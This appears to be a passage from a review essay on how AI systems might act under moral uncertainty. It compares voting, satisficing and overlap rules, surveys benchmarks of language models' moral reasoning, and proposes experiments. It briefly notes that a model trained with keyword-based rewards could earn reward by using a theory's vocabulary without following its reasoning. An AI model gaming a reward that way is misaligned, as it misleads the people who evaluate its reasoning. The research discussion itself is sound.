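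Variance voting failed in the doomsday version. The doomsday action, which scores −300 under utilitarianism and −10 under the theory of duties, is never the best option under either theory. Yet adding it often changed the agent's choice from diverting the trolley to doing nothing. The extreme score weakened utilitarianism's influence over the choice between the other two actions, just as leaving the gates alone (D) weakens the welfare theory in the flood-gate example. In a single dilemma with five people on the main track, with scores normalised over the available options, the agent needs a credence in utilitarianism of about 0.89 to divert the trolley, up from 0.5 without the doomsday action. Nash voting was unaffected in this test.

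Ecoffet and Lehman connect this trade-off with a theorem by the economist Kenneth Arrow. As they state it, if a voting method is deterministic, respects unanimous preferences and ignores irrelevant options, then one voter must dictate the result. Robust satisficing with fixed thresholds is not a counterexample, though it seems to be one, because the theorem concerns methods that don't compare voters' scales, and the thresholds mark comparable zero points on those scales. Robust satisficing also leaves some ties unresolved.

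Both methods also had technical problems. Nash voting was often unstable in training and may sometimes have no stable outcome. Penalizing large votes disproportionately, which economists usually prefer, made the instability worse. Under variance voting, the spread of a theory's scores depends on what the agent does, which itself depends on the spread. This calculation converged in the experiments, but Ecoffet and Lehman constructed a case in which it cannot. However, they found that training the agent in advance on many combinations of credences let them change the credences later without retraining it. For the flood gates, this would let a council revise the credences between seasons without commissioning a new system.

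These experiments support variance voting over Nash voting where compromise matters. They don't test robust satisficing, and their grids with two simple theories are far simpler than a river in a storm. Much of the later work on moral uncertainty in machines has been theoretical. *Accounting for Context*, for example, proves that shifting credences can lead to a choice every theory opposes.

### Language models with several ethical theories

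Takeshita and colleagues applied Bogosian's procedure to language. They trained copies of the language model DeBERTa on crowdworkers' judgements about utilitarianism, duty and virtue, and combined the copies' scores. They weighted the three theories equally because a survey of philosophers found roughly equal support for the corresponding views, at 32, 31 and 37 per cent. The combined judgements correlated to some extent with common-sense morality. The researchers also asked three doctoral students in philosophy to compare the system with Delphi, a model trained on ordinary moral opinions, and concluded that the new system could do as well or better.

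The scores are the weak point. For duty, the score is the model's estimate of the probability that an act is permissible. Takeshita and colleagues recognise that this is not a degree of choiceworthiness, but even a ranking based on it can mislead. A model might assign shoplifting a lower probability of being permissible than killing in war, and so rank shoplifting as worse. The utilitarian training data have a different fault, because crowdworkers rated the well-being of the person in each sentence instead of the well-being of everyone affected.

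A probability of permissibility would suit robust satisficing better. Takeshita and colleagues mention a possible cutoff at 0.5, so that acts with probabilities of 0.6 and 0.8 of being wrong would both count as wrong. Knoks and Slavkovik (2026), in *Metanormative Theory for RL-Based Moral Agents*, explain that good and bad come in degrees, while right and wrong do not. Expected choiceworthiness requires judgements of how good or bad an act is, but coverage requires only judgements of whether it is right or wrong. Designers should therefore check which kind of judgement a model's output represents before choosing a policy.

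Lee, Kwon and colleagues (2026), in *MET*, let the model choose from 37 ethical "grounds", including utilitarianism, care ethics, weighing theories by probability, and maximin. The model first selects the grounds that seem relevant to a situation, then reasons from them in the user's language. The test set has 1,852 situations in six languages, adapted to local culture instead of merely translated, with 9,260 descriptions of characters. For each description, the model must answer yes, no or ambiguous to whether an act is acceptable from that character's point of view.

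Lee and colleagues tested three small models with 4 to 8 billion parameters. Across three test sets, instructions alone raised one model's average score by 0.81 points out of 100 and lowered the other two models' averages by 0.46 and 3.46 points. When they also trained the models on their own correct answers to synthetic dilemmas, scores on the main test rose by an average of 3.71 points, to between 62.8 and 64.8.

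In one test case, a state ethics commission reprimanded a fire chief for letting off-duty firefighters take wood from trees they had felled. The character in the test values both public ethics and forgiveness for honest mistakes, so the correct answer when asked whether punishing the chief is acceptable is "ambiguous". An untrained model selected ten grounds but mentioned only two, both favouring punishment, and answered yes. After training, models used more of the grounds they selected (61 per cent in English, up from 52), but Lee and colleagues found cases where a model mentioned more grounds without weighing them against each other.

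*MET* is therefore relevant to the step before any of the three policies, finding the relevant moral considerations. Its correct answers come from a character's stated priorities, so a high score shows that a model can follow someone's values, but not that it can choose well when values conflict. Following someone's values is still a useful skill, since every policy needs a faithful account of each theory.

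The classifier in *Beyond Binary Moral Judgment* (Aijaz, Goel and colleagues, 2026) is also used before a choice is made. It sorts descriptions of dilemmas by the ethical theory that best fits them, and was 88.89 per cent accurate on 450 cases covering 15 varieties of theory. It represents each case as a mixture of consequentialism, duty and virtue that adds up to 1. These shares measure how well each kind of theory fits the case, which is different from a credence that the theory is true. A case about a broken promise may be 80 per cent about duty without making any theory of duty 80 per cent likely to be true. A designer who used the shares as credences would give each theory the most power in cases described in its vocabulary.

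### Proposals that use thresholds

*Normative Moral Pluralism for AI* (Yaacov, 2025) proposes a system that accepts any outcome above a moral threshold, but nobody has built it. The threshold is universal, whereas robust satisficing gives each theory its own. Yaacov's threshold excludes some conclusions, such as refusing to sacrifice one person to save a million, even if a major theory supports them. Above the threshold, the system weighs reasons from several theories and adapts to local culture, so the proposal combines a threshold with something close to expected choiceworthiness. Yaacov treats credences as measures of how much each reason contributes, rather than how likely it is to be correct.

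In Yaacov's main example, a care robot must respond when a confused elderly man, Mr Johnson, violently resists essential treatment. The robot combines minimal sedation, gentle guidance and reassurance instead of choosing between his safety and his dignity. The example shows that careful deliberation can produce an option that was not on the original list. Such an option would help under all three policies, so the example does not favour any of them. Yaacov also suggests that the slow deliberating system could train a faster one for emergencies. In the flood-gate case, designers would need to check that the fast system had learned the threshold and not only the typical choices.

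Duffey (2026), in *Admissibility Alignment*, describes a system that first rejects any policy with too high a risk of breaking a constraint, then compares the remaining policies by expected utility. Duffey ran a small simulation of the first stage. Conditions start out normal and have a 2 per cent chance of turning permanently bad at each of 20 steps. An aggressive policy earns 1.2 a step in normal conditions and a cautious one earns 1.0. Both lose 2 a step in bad conditions, and the aggressive policy loses a further 10 when bad conditions begin. A run breaks the constraint if its total is −40 or lower.

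Over 200,000 runs, the aggressive policy averaged 8.75 and broke the constraint in 7.8 per cent of runs, while the cautious policy averaged 8.87 and broke it in 2.0 per cent. These rates follow almost directly from the set-up. The cautious policy can reach −40 only if conditions turn bad at the first step, while the aggressive one does so if they turn bad at any of the first four, and 1 − 0.98⁴ is about 7.8 per cent. A 5 per cent limit on violations would reject the aggressive policy, and a 10 per cent limit would accept both.

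The simulation shows why designers might want a minimum standard for the worst outcomes as well as a good average, but it holds values fixed, so it does not test moral uncertainty. The full proposal represents uncertain values with a probability distribution, which requires the credences that robust satisficing is meant to avoid. Duffey also treats the limits as decisions for institutions, not as moral facts.

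Anthropic's constitution, which guides its deployed Claude models, comes closest to an overlap rule, because very different ethical theories condemn the acts it absolutely prohibits. But it adopts none of the three policies as a formula, and it does not require inaction whenever theories disagree.

### Whether models can supply scores, credences and thresholds

*MoReBench* (2025) tests how well language models reason within a moral theory assigned in their instructions. Models averaged 65.9 per cent on Kantian ethics and 64.8 on utilitarianism, but 58.0 on Aristotle's virtue ethics and 56.7 on David Gauthier's contractarianism, which derives morality from agreements between self-interested people. A system that relied on such models would represent some theories less faithfully than others, even before it applied any rule for choosing between them.

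Training may narrow the gap, but it can also reward the wrong behavior. *MoralReason* (2025) trains agents to reason as utilitarians, deontologists or virtue ethicists, and bases part of the reward on keywords. A model could earn some of that reward by using a theory's vocabulary without following its reasoning.

Errors in scores do not necessarily harm robust satisficing more than other rules, even though a small error can carry an option across a threshold. In the variant of the flood-gate case, spreading the water (B) has a true welfare score of 45. If the model's estimate of that score has normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 10 points, and every other score is correct, the estimate reaches the threshold of 50 about 31 per cent of the time. When it does, robust satisficing selects B instead of leaving it tied with C, and a rule of unanimous acceptance permits B instead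 of no option. But with equal credences and equal units, expected choiceworthiness also switches from C to B when the estimate passes 50. The rules change at the same score only because of the numbers in this case, but any rule has some point at which its choice changes.

Credences are harder to get from a model. Designers could ask the model for them or infer them from its repeated choices, but choices may give a false impression of certainty. Most of the models in *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) were decisive about each scenario and usually gave the rule-breaking act a probability below 0.25. Larger and newer models were more decisive. The paper suggests that training on human preferences probably penalises noncommittal answers. If so, a model that chooses the same act 95 times in 100 may have learned to sound sure, and its choices do not justify a credence of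 0.95 in the theory that favours the act.

*Who Gets the Kidney?* (2025) found a similar lack of hesitation when models had to choose between two patients for a transplant. Models very rarely chose to flip a coin, which people sometimes did. This matters for robust satisficing, which leaves B and C tied in the variant. Designers should build the tie-break into the surrounding program, since a model asked to choose may pick one and justify the choice afterwards.

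Evidence also suggests that models are biased towards particular answers, though not always in the same direction. In *Analyzing the Ethical Logic of Eight Large Language Models* (2025), seven models diverted the trolley in the standard problem and one declined to choose. Diverting it fits utilitarianism, but many people who reject utilitarianism would do the same. *Many LLMs Are More Utilitarian Than One* (2025) found that models rated moral decisions in a more utilitarian way after a group discussion than they did privately. If a thousand copies of the flood-gate system conferred, they might shift towards welfare without any new argument to justify it.

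*Beyond Verdicts*, by Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar, surveyed 69 papers from 2020 to mid-2025 that evaluate the moral competence of language models. Of these, 28 measured whether a model judges similar cases or repeated questions consistently, and Snoswell and colleagues call the results on consistency discouraging. Most of the models tested are much older than the leading systems of late 2026, which may do better. In *MET*, when a single small model selected grounds repeatedly, agreement between its runs was 0.468, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Agreement between different models was 0.259. If designers let a model choose the list of theories, the list could therefore change between runs, and coverage and unanimity both depend heavily on it.

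Researchers know least about thresholds. Only 10 of the 69 papers checked whether a model's verdicts fell within an acceptable range, while 52 compared them with a supposedly correct answer. To apply several theories in turn, a model would have to adopt different moral outlooks, but only 13 papers tested whether instructions could make it do so. Nearly all the papers also gave models tidy descriptions with the morally relevant facts already picked out. An AI system controlling flood gates would receive water levels, maps and messages, and might not notice that a road it was about to flood was the only way out of a village.

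For now, it is probably safest for models to predict what each option would do and draft the scores, while people set the thresholds and any credences beforehand.

### How to compare the three directly

A direct test should distinguish errors caused by a system's inputs from errors caused by its decision rule. In *Aggregation Problems in Machine Ethics and AI Alignment*, Baum and Slavkovik (2025) divide a machine's moral decision into three stages: evaluating the morally relevant features of each option, classifying the options as permissible or not, and selecting one. If a system floods a valley because it misjudged how many people live there, the error is in the first stage, and changing the selection rule may not help.

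Researchers could begin with 300 realistic decisions about floods, hospital beds and emergency supplies. Each would have four options, including leaving things as they are. Supporters of several ethical theories would score the options. Before seeing the cases, separate groups would set thresholds and floors and state their credences. A program would apply each of the three policies to the same human scores. In a second round, a language model would score the options instead. If a policy did well in the first round and badly in the second, the model's scores would be the cause. A model that chose freely, without any of the three policies, would provide a baseline.

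Which rule does best in an experiment could depend on how researchers measure success. Robust satisficing would do best if they counted thresholds met, expected choiceworthiness if they used weighted averages, and an overlap rule if they counted only the times a system took an active step that some theory rejects. The main measure should therefore be independent of all three rules. A panel of people like those affected could read each decision, without knowing which rule produced it, and say whether they would accept it and how serious any wrong was.

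Most of the effort should go into cases where the policies disagree. Suppose two policies choose differently in 60 of the 300 cases, and the panel prefers one policy's choice in 39 of those. If the panel had no preference between the policies, a split at least that uneven would occur about 3 per cent of the time. The original flood-gate case would be useless for comparing robust satisficing with unanimous acceptance, because both choose B.

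The researchers would also present each case in several forms, which could include rewording it, describing one option as two, adding an option nobody would choose, and dividing one theory into versions. *Are Language Models Consequentialist or Deontological Moral Reasoners?* (2025) varied whether models gave their reasons before or after deciding, and a direct test could do the same. That study also repeated the question, up to ten times, when a model refused or did not answer in the required format. A test of overlap rules should record refusals instead, because declining to choose is one of the results it has to measure.

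Two findings would count against robust satisficing. One is that the panel often judges its choices seriously wrong despite their high coverage. The other is that many decisions change when researchers divide theories and move thresholds within the range that the theories' supporters accept. Adding a floor might fix the first problem but not the second.

Expected choiceworthiness would look worse if its results often depended on exchange rates that nobody could defend, or if people's credences changed enough between two sessions to reverse the result. Researchers should also count how often a theory with a credence below 5 per cent decided the outcome, and ask the panel whether it should have.

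The clearest evidence against an overlap rule would be many cases in which a system following it did nothing although another option was better under every theory. That fault would matter less if the system could usually contact a person in time, so the test should include both emergencies and decisions that can wait a day.

Some of the decisions should come in series of ten that affect the same people, because a policy that looks fair in each case may put every loss on one village.
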